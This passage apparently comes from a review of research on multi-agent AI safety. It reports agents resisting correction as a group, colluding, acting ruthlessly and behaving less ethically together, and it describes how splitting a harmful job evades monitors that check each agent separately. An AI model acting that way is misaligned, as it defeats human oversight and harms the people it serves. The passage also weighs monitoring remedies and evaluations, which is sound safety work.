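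Anderson cites work by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. Makins and colleagues found that monitoring each agent separately fails when an attacker splits a harmful job into parts that look harmless. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showed that a group of agents can fail to accept correction even when each member accepts it. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents is currently easy to prevent, though Anderson suspects that realistic versions of such ideas are hard to simulate.

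There is less evidence for the remedies. Anderson recommends that the model monitoring a group should always differ from the models in it, and ideally come from a different family, so that whatever misleads the agents is less likely to mislead the monitor too. The reasoning is sound, but he reports no trial comparing a different model with the same model as monitor. The clearest before-and-after result in his review comes from the change to Opus 4.8's training, and it covers one developer's models in one test.

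A remedy for one danger can make another worse. Training to cooperate may have helped OpenAI's agents collude, while training to resist exploitation apparently made Claude models ruthless in business. Agents in Anthropic's migration experiment fought when they should have talked, whereas the Hugging Face agents communicated on tasks they should have done alone. A useful evaluation would test the same agents in both situations, before and after any change to their training, and count the change as a success only if neither fighting nor collusion got worse.
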